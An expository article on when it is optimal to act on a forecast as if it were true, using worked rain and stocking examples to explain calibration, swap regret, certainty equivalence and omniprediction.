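# Acting on a forecast as if it were correct: when it is sound, and for whom

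## Forecasts, actions and regret

A forecast is an estimate of something still unknown, such as the chance of rain tomorrow, next month's demand for electricity, or the probability that a patient has a certain disease. People mostly want forecasts because they have to act before they find out. The simplest way to use a forecast is to take it as true and choose whatever would then be best. Someone more suspicious might discount it, correct it for past errors, or ignore it. Whether any of these helps depends less on the forecast's accuracy than on whether its errors have an exploitable pattern.

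In *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023) ask when it is a good idea to react to a prediction as if it were correct. One of their two purposes is to design decision procedures. For example, a program that picks a route across a city every morning can first predict the travel time on each road and then take the route with the shortest predicted time. If the predictions have the right properties, the second step needs nothing more sophisticated. They call this design predict-then-act.

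The other purpose is to coordinate people who do not run a learning algorithm themselves. A public forecaster issues one prediction, and thousands of people with different aims each do what looks best given that prediction. With a suitable forecast, each might do about as well as if they had run such an algorithm. In *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024), Roth and Shi construct forecasts that give all such followers low swap regret at once, whatever their aims.

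### The cost-loss problem

Meteorologists have long used a small model of this situation, which Richardson (2003), in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to work by Ångström in 1922. Suppose a stallholder at an open-air market decides each morning whether to hire a cover. The cover costs 20 whether or not it rains. Without it, she loses goods worth 100 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry.

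The *outcome* is the unknown quantity being forecast, here rain (1) or no rain (0). The *payoff function* gives the decision maker's gain for each pair of action and outcome: −20 for protecting in either weather, −100 for going without protection when it rains, and 0 for going without when it doesn't. The *best response* to a forecast is the action with the highest average payoff if the forecast is true. When the chance of rain is *p*, protecting costs 20 and going without costs 100*p* on average, so the best response is to protect whenever *p* exceeds 0.2. At exactly 0.2, the two actions are equally good. For any cost *C* of protecting and loss *L* from going without when it rains, the threshold is *C*/*L*.

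A *straightforward decision maker*, in the terminology of Noarov and colleagues, plays the best response to every forecast and does nothing cleverer.

The threshold for acting depends on the user, not the forecaster, so a probability can serve people whom a bare "rain" or "no rain" would not. Richardson collects some of these threshold ratios from field studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. If a raisin grower and a road crew each trust a forecast that gives a 10% chance of the weather they fear, the grower should act and the crew should not.

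The model is still in daily use, including by developers of machine-learned weather models, who score their systems with it. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that such systems are of limited help on precipitation and wind speed when the ratio is below 0.01, where users have to act on very small probabilities. The model assumes that the user cares about average expense, as the stallholder here does. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works through a month of daily warnings about a rare hazard and finds that average loss is lowest when the warning system raises a false alarm on 8% of the uneventful days. For someone who mainly fears a ruinous month, the best rate is 23%.

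### A hundred days of rain forecasts

Suppose the stallholder keeps a log for 100 days. The forecaster used only three figures in that time.

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Cost if always protected | Cost if never protected | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 1,000 | 500 | Go without |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 600 | 900 | Protect |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 400 | 1,200 | Protect |
| All days | 100 | 26 | 2,000 | 2,600 | |

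Following the forecast costs 500 + 600 + 400 = 1,500. Protecting every day costs 2,000 and never protecting costs 2,600.

Extreme caution also leads to protecting every day. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) describes two extremes. One is to choose the best action as if the forecast were fully correct, and the other is to treat the forecast as if it carried no information and choose the action whose worst case is least bad. The stallholder's worst case is a loss of 20 with a cover and 100 without, so the cautious extreme means using a cover every morning, which costs her 500 in this log.

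Someone who knew the weather in advance would have hired a cover on only the 26 wet days and paid 520. Richardson measures the value of a forecast as its saving over the better fixed policy, divided by the saving that perfect knowledge would bring. Here that is 500 out of 1,480, about a third. The other 980 was lost on the five days when the stall stood uncovered in the rain and the 29 days when the stallholder paid for a cover that she turned out not to need.

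The forecasts are *calibrated*, so none of this counts against the forecaster's honesty. On the days when the forecaster gave a particular chance of rain, it rained with that frequency. It rained on 5 of the 50 days given a 10% chance, 9 of the 30 given 30%, and 12 of the 20 given 60%.

### Three kinds of regret

Perfect foresight is an unfair standard for judging the stallholder, since nothing she could have done with these forecasts would have brought her bill down to 520. A fairer test compares her with other rules that she could have followed using what she had. Regret is the result of that comparison. Fix a set of alternative rules, work out what the best of them would have earned on the same days, and subtract what the decision maker did earn. Over *T* days,

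$$\text{regret} = \max_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,u(\phi_t, y_t) - u(a_t, y_t)\,\big],$$

where *u* is the payoff function, *y*ₜ the outcome on day *t*, *a*ₜ the action she took and *φ*ₜ the action that the alternative rule *φ* would have taken. The three kinds of regret differ only in which rules they allow as alternatives.

*External regret* compares the decision maker's choices only with fixed actions, which are the same every day. The better of the two fixed actions costs 2,000 over the log and the stallholder paid 1,500, so her external regret is −500, or −5 a day. External regret on a given task can be negative, as Hu and Wu (2024) point out in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, and it is negative whenever the decision maker has done better than every fixed action.

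*Swap regret* allows rules that replace every instance of an action with the same action, which may be the original one. With two actions there are four such rules. One of them changes nothing, so swap regret can never be negative. She went without a cover on 50 days, five of them wet, and using one on all those days would have cost 1,000 instead of 500. She used a cover on the other 50 days, 21 of them wet, and going without would have cost 2,100 instead of 1,000. Neither swap would have lowered her costs, so her swap regret is 0.

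*Forecast-level regret* allows any rule from forecasts to actions. Three forecasts and two actions make eight rules, but none would have saved the stallholder money, because she already took the cheaper option in each row of the table. Her forecast-level regret is therefore also 0. Gopalan and Hu (2025) call this quantity Calibration Fixed Decision Loss in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. Of the three kinds of regret, this one answers the opening question literally, since it is zero exactly when no other use of the forecast would have paid more. Calibration guarantees that it is zero for every payoff function.

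The three kinds of regret are in increasing order of strength because each uses a set of rules that contains the previous set. "Always protect" is a swap rule that replaces both actions with protecting. Every swap rule is also a rule from forecasts to actions, because the forecast determines what a straightforward decision maker does, and that action determines its replacement. The best rule in a set is at least as good as the best rule in any smaller set it contains, so external regret is never more than swap regret, and swap regret is never more than forecast-level regret.

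These gaps can cost the stallholder money. Suppose the forecasts stay the same but some of the rain moves, so that only 3 of the 30% days and 18 of the 60% days are wet. She still pays 1,500 and still has 21 wet days among the 50 on which she protected, so her external and swap regret do not change. But it now rains on only a tenth of the days with a 30% forecast, and leaving the cover off on those days would have saved her 300. Swapping actions cannot capture that saving, because a swap rule depends only on her action, which was the same on the 30% and 60% days. Kiyani and colleagues describe swap regret as treating "actions as a bottleneck", which fits this example.

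The other gap requires much worse forecasts. Suppose 15 of the 50 days with a 10% forecast are wet, and only 5 of the remaining 50. Following the forecast now costs 2,500, and either fixed action would have cost 2,000, so her external regret is 500. Swapping both actions, so that she protects when the forecast tells her not to and goes without when it tells her to protect, would have cost 1,500, so her swap regret is 1,000. With only two actions, swap regret is positive only if external regret is too. With three or more, a decision maker can do as well as every fixed action and still make the same correctable mistake each time she plays one of them.

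### Two settings

Results about following forecasts come in two settings, and the same words mean slightly different things in each.

In the first, cases come independently from a fixed distribution. The usual example is a hospital, where a predictor trained on old patient records is used on new patients of the same kind. Calibration and regret are then properties of the distribution, with expected values replacing the averages in the log. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines swap regret this way. If it is zero, no swap rule would do better on average on future cases either, as long as the distribution doesn't change.

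The second setting drops that assumption. Noarov and colleagues describe it as a game in rounds. The forecaster may first see some context, such as the season or the air pressure. It then chooses a probability distribution over possible predictions and draws one at random. An adversary chooses the outcome. The adversary may know the whole history and the forecaster's method, but not the result of the current round's random draw. The adversary stands for the absence of assumptions about how outcomes arise. A guarantee that holds for the worst possible sequence also holds for a drifting climate, a market full of other traders, or a pattern that no one has thought of. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can come arbitrarily close to calibration even in this setting, which surprised people at the time.

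Judgement in this second setting is always made in hindsight, on the sequence that occurred, but the arithmetic is the same in both settings. Gopalan and Hu link the two by treating the days as the population and giving each of the *T* days equal weight, so that an average over the log becomes an expectation. The hundred-day rain example can therefore be read either as a log or as a distribution in which half of all cases carry a 10% forecast, and so on, and every figure computed above holds on both readings.

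What a reader can infer from those figures depends on how the rain was generated. If an adversary chose it, zero regret after 100 days does not guarantee zero regret on day 101. If the days are a sample from a distribution, the log can show regret that does not exist in the distribution. Suppose the forecaster had never repeated a figure, giving 10.1% one day and 9.8% the next. Some rule from forecasts to actions would then pick out exactly the 26 wet days, at a cost of 520, and the stallholder's forecast-level regret would be 980 even if every forecast had been the true chance of rain. A longer log may not remove this error. Bairaktari and colleagues give an example, with a squared-error payoff and a perfectly calibrated source, in which the apparent regret stays above one ninth per case however large the sample is.

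## When one predicted number can stand in for an uncertain outcome

The chance of rain fully describes the uncertainty about whether it will rain, because there are only two possible outcomes. Most quantities that people forecast can take many values, and their average doesn't show how much they might vary. Even if a forecast of next month's demand exactly matches the average, the decision that would be best if demand equaled the forecast can still be a poor one, depending on the shape of the payoff function.

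### The linearity condition

Most theorems about following forecasts assume that, for each action, the payoff is linear in the quantity forecast. (Strictly, it may be affine, since adding a constant does no harm.) For an action *a* and an outcome *y*, this means

$$u(a,y) = r_0(a) + r(a)\,y,$$

where *r*(*a*) is what each extra unit of the outcome is worth to someone who has chosen *a*. If the outcome is a vector, such as the travel times on all the roads in a city, each entry has its own coefficient. The coefficients can depend on the action in any way. Taking averages gives

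$$\mathbb{E}[u(a,Y)] = r_0(a) + r(a)\,\mathbb{E}[Y] = u(a,\mathbb{E}[Y]).$$

The left side is the action's average return, and the right side is its return if the outcome were certain to equal its mean. When the two sides are equal for every action, the action that is best if the outcome equals its mean is also best on average, so the decision maker needs only the correct mean.

A yes-or-no outcome always meets the condition, because a straight line fits any two points. The condition also holds for a commuter who wants the shortest average journey, since the time for a route is the sum of the times for its roads. It fails for a commuter who has 35 minutes and cares only about arriving on time. If one road always takes 30 minutes and another is equally likely to take 20 or 40, both average 30 minutes, but the second makes her late half the time.

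The linearity condition is slightly stronger than necessary. The best response depends only on the differences between the actions' payoffs, so a non-linear term that is the same for every action doesn't affect which action is best.

### A stocking problem

Suppose a shop buys a perishable product for 2 a unit and sells it for 10. Demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150 units, and unsold units are worthless. If the shop orders *q* units and demand is *D*, it sells whichever is smaller and earns 10 min(*q*, *D*) − 2*q*.

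| Order | Profit if demand is 50 | Profit if demand is 150 | Average profit | Profit if demand were exactly 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 100 | 300 | 800 | 550 | 800 |
| 150 | 200 | 1,200 | 700 | 700 |

Mean demand is 100, and an owner who treats a forecast of 100 as certain would order 100 and expect to earn 800. Because demand varies, that order would earn 550 on average, while ordering 150 would earn 700 on average.

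With 150 units in stock, the shop never runs out, so its profit rises in a straight line with demand, and the profit at mean demand equals the average profit. With 100 units, profit stops rising once demand reaches 100. Each customer short of 100 reduces revenue by 10, but customers beyond 100 add nothing. Treating the forecast as certain therefore overstates the value of ordering 100 units by 250, which is enough to reverse the ranking of the two orders.

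The forecasts are calibrated, since demand averages 100 on the days with a forecast of 100. But ordering 150 whenever the forecast is 100 would earn the owner 150 more a day, so the owner's forecast-level regret is 150 a day. Calibrated forecasts of the mean rule out such regret only when payoffs are linear in the outcome.

A different single number would have worked for her. An extra unit costs 2 and brings in 10 if it sells, so it is worth ordering as long as its chance of selling is above 20%. She should therefore order the 80th percentile of demand, which is 150 here. A shop that could charge only 3 would need a two-thirds chance of selling each unit and should order 50. Ordering the mean would be wrong for both shops, and each needs a different percentile.

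Forecasters can calibrate percentiles as well as means. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) replaces the usual forecast error with a function that averages zero when the forecast is right. For the 80th percentile, the function is 0.2 when demand is at or below the forecast and −0.8 when it is above. This version of calibration needs demand to be spread smoothly; in the two-value example, no forecast makes the average zero. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) avoids that assumption by measuring the forecaster's error as the swap regret of a decision maker who uses the forecast.

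Calibration is harder for variance, because even a perfect forecaster can fail the test. Suppose a forecaster knows each day's demand exactly, and it is 50 on half the days and 150 on the rest. The correct variance forecast is 0 every day, yet the variance of demand across all those days is 2,500. Noarov and Roth proved in 2023 that forecasts of a statistic can pass such tests only if the statistic is *elicitable*, meaning roughly that some scoring rule rewards an honest report of it. The mean and the percentiles are elicitable, but the variance is not. A forecaster can instead predict the mean of demand and the mean of its square, which together determine the variance.

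### Certainty equivalence

Squared costs are curved, and yet a mean is enough for them. Suppose a planner chooses *a*, a random disturbance *ξ* with mean *μ* and variance *σ*² then adds to it, and the cost is the squared distance of the result from a target *k*. Write *ξ* as *μ* plus its deviation from *μ*. When the planner expands the square, the cross term averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a+\xi-k)^2\big] = (a+\mu-k)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

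The best choice is *a* = *k* − *μ*, the same as if the disturbance were certain to equal its mean. Uncertainty adds *σ*² to the expected loss of every action, so it doesn't change their ranking. This *σ*² is the common term described earlier, and it doesn't depend on *a* because the only non-linear term in *ξ* is *ξ*², which does not involve *a*.

Economists call this property *certainty equivalence*. In 1956, Herbert Simon published a version for decisions over many periods. Klein, in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, traces it to research on production planning that the US military funded at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. The sponsors wanted rules that a middle manager could set up with a few hours' use of a desk calculator and a clerk could update in five minutes a month, so a rule that needed only expected demand suited them.

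Theil generalised the result in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957). Under certain conditions, the first action of the best long-run strategy is the one the planner would choose if every uncertain element equalled its mean. The theorem covers only the first action because the planner will know more by the time the second is due. Theil later explained in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* that the planner can repeat the procedure after a year, when the second period has become the first.

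Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, list the assumptions as a quadratic objective, linear laws for how the situation evolves, and normally distributed shocks. The University of Iowa lecture notes *Quadratic Criterion / Linear Dynamics* don't require a normal distribution, only independent shocks with finite means and second moments. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* checks the result numerically by raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 3. The planner's rule stays the same, while the loss due to noise grows with the variance.

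Acting on the mean may not be best when the uncertainty is not additive. Suppose the effect of the planner's action *a* is uncertain, so that the cost of missing the target *k* is (*ha* − *k*)², where *h* has mean *m* and variance *v*. The average cost is then (*ma* − *k*)² + *va*². The variance multiplies the square of the action, so a larger action carries more risk. With a target of 100, a mean effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, acting as if the effect were exactly 1 leads to an action of 100, but the best action is 80.

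Limits on what the planner can do also cause problems, and the Iowa notes call the inability to impose them the method's major deficiency. In a single period, a limit is harmless because the best permitted action is the one closest to the unconstrained best. Over several periods, a planner who may be unable to correct a mistake later has reason to leave a margin now, and the size of that margin depends on how uncertain the future is.

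The squared cost also matters. If the cost is instead the plain distance between action and outcome, the average cost of acting on the mean can be up to three times the optimum, according to a 1969 bound by Witsenhausen that *Certainty equivalence* (2024) reproduces. For example, if the outcome is −1 with 99% probability and 99 otherwise, its mean is 0. If the only available actions are −1 and +1, both are equally far from the mean, so the forecast gives no reason to prefer either. But the average cost is 1 for −1 and 2.96 for +1.

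### Forecasting the whole distribution

The general repair is to forecast something richer than a mean. If the forecast is a list of probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ for *n* possible outcomes, the average payoff of an action is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,u(a,y_i),$$

which is linear in the probabilities whatever the payoff function looks like. The shop owner who hears "50 or 150, with equal chance" can compute the fourth column of the table and order 150. Noarov and colleagues point out that their results on linear payoffs cover this case, so the linearity condition excludes no payoff function once the forecast is a full distribution.

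Not every part of the distribution has to be equally good. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), which applies this rule to weather-dependent decisions, observes that calibration is essential where the costs of two actions cross but unnecessary over outcomes where one action is clearly cheaper.

The drawback of forecasting a probability for every outcome is the number of probabilities required. If demand for one product can be anywhere from 0 to 150 units, the forecast needs 151 probabilities. For five such products with related demand, it needs one for each combination, or about 79 billion. The difficulty of calibrating a forecast also grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

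### Forecasting a few well-chosen statistics

A shop that can order only 50, 100 or 150 units needs to know only its average sales at each stock level, here 50, 75 and 100 units, and not the whole distribution of demand. For a given order, average profit is linear in average sales, even though profit is not linear in demand. The shop can therefore multiply average sales by the price and subtract the cost of the order. If each unit costs 2 and sells for 10, the average profits are 400, 550 and 700. If the price is 3, the same sales figures give 50, 25 and 0.

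Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, turn this into a general method. They look for functions *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ of the outcome such that every loss in some family is, to within an error *δ*, a weighted sum of them:

$$\ell(a,y) \approx r_0(a) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(a)\,s_i(y).$$

The forecaster predicts the averages of these functions, and each user best-responds using their own weights. The number of averages the forecaster must predict depends on the family of losses.

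| Family of losses | Statistics needed |
|---|---|
| Convex in one quantity, slope at most 1 | About 1/*δ*^(2/3), apart from logarithms |
| Any loss in *d* quantities with slope at most *L* | About (*L*/*δ*)^*d* |
| Sum of *p*-th powers of the errors in *d* quantities | *pd*, with no approximation error |
| Cobb–Douglas (a product of powers of *d* quantities) | About (1/*δ*)^(ln *d*) |
| Leontief (set by the scarcest of *d* inputs) | Exponential in *d*, polynomial in 1/*δ* |

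For an error of 0.01 and a slope of 1, the second row gives 100 statistics for one quantity and 10 billion for five quantities. Knowing more about the users' losses can therefore save a lot of work.

Lu and colleagues prove that users who follow such forecasts have low swap regret even when an adversary chooses the outcomes. The guarantee extends to *omniprediction*, in which one predictor lets users with many different losses each compete with a set of benchmark policies. Their bound on regret has two parts. One is 2*δ*, from the approximation, and the other shrinks as the record grows but increases with the number of statistics. A finer approximation uses more statistics, so it needs a longer record. If we balance the two parts and ignore logarithms, halving the bound takes four times as many rounds for the power losses. For general losses, it takes eight times as many with one quantity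 and 4,096 times as many with ten. These are upper bounds, and a better method might need fewer rounds.

If each user incurs a penalty when demand passes a threshold, and the thresholds can be anywhere, any fixed, finite list of statistics will work badly for some users. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for the family of all bounded proper losses, which are scoring rules that reward honest probabilities and can jump at arbitrary thresholds.

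An infinite list of statistics is sometimes manageable. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers losses made of two straight pieces with a bend at an unknown point, which is the shape of the shop's profit. The statistics are min(*c*, *y*) for every possible *c*, which for the shop means sales at every possible stock level. Users name an action and a loss function, and the system returns an estimate of the average loss without showing them the infinite list.

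Checking such estimates is hard when users play exact best responses. Tang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to tell whether the estimates match users' actual losses grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of statistics. This blocks the known methods for improving an existing forecaster, which rely on repeated checks. It doesn't rule out good forecasts, since a forecaster who always announces the overall average passes the check trivially.

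The difficulty disappears if users choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(−*β* × estimated loss), instead of always choosing the action with the lowest estimated loss. A small difference in the estimates then causes only a small change in behaviour, and the number of samples required no longer depends on the number of statistics. However, users sometimes take an action that looks slightly worse, so strictly they are no longer straightforward decision makers. With three actions, losses between 0 and 1 and *β* = 100, this adds at most about 0.02 to their loss per decision.

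### What the condition assumes about risk

Lu and colleagues describe linear losses as a model of risk-neutral people, while Kiyani and colleagues note that linearity allows arbitrary utilities over a set of outcomes. Both are right, because they mean different forecasts. Only someone indifferent to risk can rely on a forecast of the mean amount of money, but a risk-averse person can rely on a forecast that gives a probability distribution, provided that the payoffs are her utilities rather than sums of money.

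Suppose the shop owner's utility is the logarithm of a day's profit, so that halving the profit lowers her utility by as much as doubling it would raise it. An order of *q* units between 50 and 150 earns 500 − 2*q* on a bad day and 8*q* on a good one. Her average utility is highest at 125 units, which earn 250 or 1,000. Ordering 150 would maximise her average profit, but 125 is still a best response to the forecast "50 or 150, with equal chance".

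The forecast user's utility has to depend on the outcome that the forecast describes. A market trader who fears a ruinous month cares about her total earnings for the month, and the utility of that total is not the sum of daily utilities. She would need probabilities for whole months of weather, and there are more than a billion possible sequences of rainy and dry days in a 30-day month.

People who do not maximise expected utility do not meet the condition, even with a full distribution. An owner who judges each order by its worst possible day orders 50 and earns 400 whatever happens. She orders 50 whether the chance of high demand is 50% or 99%, and switches to 150 only when high demand is certain. Her valuation jumps at that point, whereas a linear one would change steadily with the probabilities. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends that the forecast for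 such a person be a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a stated probability. If low demand has a 1% chance, a 95% set can leave it out, and she can order 150 knowing that she will earn 1,200 with at least 95% probability.

Someone may also distrust the model behind the forecast. Hansen and Sargent show that in the quadratic setting such a person can follow the two steps of certainty equivalence, changing only the second. She optimises as if the future were known, then inserts forecasts from a deliberately pessimistic version of the model. Her action is still a best response to the forecasts she uses, but it now depends on the amount of noise, which ordinary certainty equivalence ignores.

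## Why calibration makes following the forecast optimal

A decision maker whose payoffs are linear in the outcome needs to know only the outcome's mean. Nobody can check the mean for a single day, because the day happens once and is either wet or dry. Calibration can be checked because it is a condition on groups of days, and it is enough to make following the forecast the best policy.

### The exact definition

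Suppose cases come from a fixed distribution, and let *P* be the forecast and *Y* the outcome. The forecaster is *calibrated* if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid P = v] = v$$

for every value *v* that the forecaster uses. In other words, the outcome averages *v* among all the cases with a forecast of *v*. When the forecast is a list of probabilities, *v* stands for the whole list, and each event must occur with its listed frequency among the cases that share that list. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, calls this distribution calibration.

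For a finite sequence of *T* days, let *n*(*v*) be the number of days with a forecast of *v*, and let *ȳ*(*v*) be the mean outcome on those days. The record is perfectly calibrated if *ȳ*(*v*) = *v* for every forecast in it. Few real records are, if only because it can't rain on exactly 30% of seven days. The usual measure of the shortfall, which *Calibeating* sets out for rain forecasts, is the average squared gap:

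$$K = \sum_{v}\frac{n(v)}{T}\,\big(v-\bar y(v)\big)^2 .$$

The stallholder's 100-day log has *K* = 0. In the altered log, 3 of the 30 days with a 30% forecast and 18 of the 20 days with a 60% forecast were wet, so *K* is 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.03. A forecasting method is calibrated if *K* tends to zero as the record grows.

The standard definition of calibration comes from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Dawid imagines an endless sequence of weather forecasts, takes the days on which the stated chance of rain was close to some value, and finds the long-run share of those days on which it rained. Plotting that share against the forecast gives the forecaster's calibration curve, which is the diagonal if the forecaster is well calibrated. Experienced weather forecasters came close to the diagonal, according to a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler that Dawid cites.

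The definition does not involve the true chance of rain on any given day. As Gopalan and Hu point out, one calibrated forecaster can therefore give a 60% chance for tomorrow while another gives 30%. This is possible because the two forecasters sort the days into different groups. Someone who had announced 26% on all hundred mornings of the stallholder's log would also have been calibrated, since 26 of the days were wet.

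### Why no other rule does better

If forecasts are calibrated, then for every payoff function that is linear in the outcome, no rule from forecasts to actions earns more on average than the best response to each forecast. The proof below uses averages over a finite record, but it also works for a distribution if expectations replace the averages.

Take any rule *φ*, which plays the action *φ*(*v*) whenever the forecast is *v*. Start by grouping the days by forecast:

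$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(\phi(p_t),y_t)=\sum_v\frac{n(v)}{T}\Big[\frac{1}{n(v)}\sum_{t:\,p_t=v}u(\phi(v),y_t)\Big].$$

Within a group, the action is always the same and the payoff is linear in the outcome. The average payoff in the bracket is therefore the payoff at the average outcome, *u*(*φ*(*v*), *ȳ*(*v*)). Calibration means that *ȳ*(*v*) equals *v*, so the whole sum becomes

$$\sum_v\frac{n(v)}{T}\,u(\phi(v),v)\;\le\;\sum_v\frac{n(v)}{T}\,u(a^*(v),v).$$

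The outcomes no longer appear in the expression. Each group is left with the payoff that *φ*(*v*) would bring if the forecast were true, and the best response *a*\*(*v*) is by definition the action that maximizes this payoff, so the inequality follows. Applying the same steps to the rule *a*\* shows that the right-hand side is what a straightforward decision maker actually earned, which completes the proof.

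Over the log, the stallholder's eight possible rules would have cost her the following amounts.

| Forecasts on which she hires a cover | Total cost |
|---|---|
| None | 2,600 |
| 10% only | 3,100 |
| 30% only | 2,300 |
| 60% only | 1,800 |
| 10% and 30% | 2,800 |
| 10% and 60% | 2,300 |
| 30% and 60% (best response) | 1,500 |
| All | 2,000 |

Any more elaborate use of the forecast amounts to one of these rules. If she suspects the forecaster of exaggerating and halves every figure, she gets 5%, 15% and 30%, hires a cover only on the days with a 60% forecast, and pays 1,800. If she tosses a coin to choose between rules, her expected cost is an average of their costs, so it can't be lower than 1,500 either.

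The proof also shows that she can rely on the forecast to predict what a policy will cost. If she had known in advance only how many days would get each of the three forecasts (50, 30 and 20), she could have budgeted 50 × 10 for expected losses and 50 × 20 for covers, exactly the 1,500 she paid. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes that calibration is strictly weaker than knowing the best possible probabilities, yet users can act as though they knew them.

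Because the result covers every payoff function, forecasters need not know anything about the decision-makers. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was not calibrated. The ordering team had learned to buy more than the model suggested. When the company switched to a neural network that was calibrated and much more accurate, it lost money until the team unlearned this habit. If both models had been calibrated, the new one would have been an immediate improvement.

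### If the forecasts are miscalibrated, someone loses by trusting them

Suppose the days with a 30% forecast turn out wet only 10% of the time. Anyone whose threshold for protecting lies between 10% and 30% protects on those days and would have done better not to. This includes the road crew, whose threshold is 12.5%, and the stallholder, whose threshold is 20%. The raisin grower, who protects above 3%, would protect at either 10% or 30%, and so loses nothing.

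The same construction works for any miscalibrated record of yes-or-no outcomes. If *ȳ*(*v*) differs from *v* for some forecast *v*, consider a cost-loss problem whose threshold *C*/*L* lies strictly between them. When *ȳ*(*v*) is lower than *v*, following the forecast means paying *C* for protection on each day with that forecast, although going without would cost only *ȳ*(*v*)*L* on average. When *ȳ*(*v*) is higher, following the forecast means going without protection, although protecting would cost less on average. In both cases, a rule that changes only the action at *v* saves an average of |*C* − *ȳ*(*v*)*L*| per day with that forecast. So if following the forecast leaves zero forecast-level regret in every cost-loss problem, the forecasts must be calibrated.

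### Swap regret needs more than two actions

Swap regret can be zero even when some forecasts are badly wrong, as the stallholder's was in the altered log despite the errors in the 30% forecasts. Changing her threshold would not expose those errors. Any other threshold between 10% and 30% leads to the same actions and the same result. With a threshold between 30% and 60%, she would protect on 20 days, 90% of them wet, and go without on 80, 10% of them wet. With a threshold below 10% she would always protect, and with one above 60% she never would. Rain fell on 26% of days, so both choices are right for those thresholds. In every case, she would gain nothing by swapping one action for the other. Every two-action problem with a yes-or-no outcome either reduces to a threshold like this or has one action that is always at least as good as the other, so swap regret cannot detect the error in any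 of them.

However, two actions can sort the days into only two groups. Suppose the stallholder can also hire a tarpaulin, which costs 8 and cuts her loss on a wet day from 100 to 30. At a 30% chance of rain, the tarpaulin costs 17 on average, against 20 for the cover and 30 for no protection. It is not the best response to a forecast of 10% or 60%, so she hires it only on the days with a 30% forecast. In the altered log, hiring the tarpaulin on those 30 days costs her 240, plus 90 in damage. Leaving the stall unprotected on those days would have cost 300, so her swap regret is 30 over the log.

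Adding actions until each forecast has its own gives a general proof. Let the action be a guess *a* between 0 and 1, and let the payoff be −(*a* − *y*)². As with the planner's squared costs, the best response is to act on the mean, so someone who hears a forecast of *v* guesses *v*. Different forecasts then lead to different actions, and a swap rule can treat each forecast separately. On the days with a forecast of *v*, the best replacement is to guess *ȳ*(*v*), and the saving per day is

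$$\frac{1}{n(v)}\sum_{t:\,p_t=v}\big[(v-y_t)^2-(\bar y(v)-y_t)^2\big]=\big(v-\bar y(v)\big)^2 .$$

The average of this over the record is the calibration score *K*. A single payoff function can therefore detect every kind of miscalibration, because its swap regret is zero only if the forecasts are calibrated. Bairaktari and colleagues, who use the same guessing task to study sampling error, state the general result that forecasts are calibrated if and only if following them brings no swap regret in any decision problem.

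The first link between calibration and regret came from game theory. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) proved that if two players meet repeatedly and each best-responds to calibrated forecasts of the other's moves, their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, in which neither player gains by replacing one recommended action with another. The proof takes all the rounds on which a player chose some action *x*. The forecasts to which *x* is a best response form a convex set, so *x* is also a best response to the average of the forecasts on those rounds. Calibration makes that average match the opponent's actual moves on those rounds, so no replacement for *x* would have earned more. The 1998 theorem mentioned earlier, from Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration*, shows that the players can always produce such forecasts by randomising.

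### Regret as a calibration score

A *scoring rule* assigns a loss *L*(*v*, *y*) to a forecast *v* when the outcome is *y*. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster who knows the true chances minimises the average loss by reporting them. The best-known example is the Brier score, (*v* − *y*)². *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) uses proper scoring rules to establish an exact connection between calibration and regret.

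Every payoff function induces a scoring rule, in which the loss from a forecast is the loss of someone who acted on it:

$$L_u(v,y)=-u(a^*(v),y).$$

*L*ᵤ(*v*, *m*) is the average loss when the outcome averages *m*. The rule is proper because *a*\*(*m*) is the best action when the outcome averages *m*, so no other forecast can lead to a better action. The stallholder's rule assigns a loss of 20 to any forecast above 20%, whatever the weather. It assigns a forecast below 20% a loss of 100 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If she paid a forecaster by this rule, the forecaster would have no reason to lie, but also no reason to distinguish a 30% day from a 60% day.

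Conversely, every proper scoring rule comes from a decision problem. In that problem, people choose a number as their action, and their loss is the rule's penalty for that number. Their best response to a forecast is to repeat it, so the problem induces the original rule. Foster and Hart call this equivalence well known and cite work by Savage from 1971. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) uses it to treat all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1 as scoring rules.

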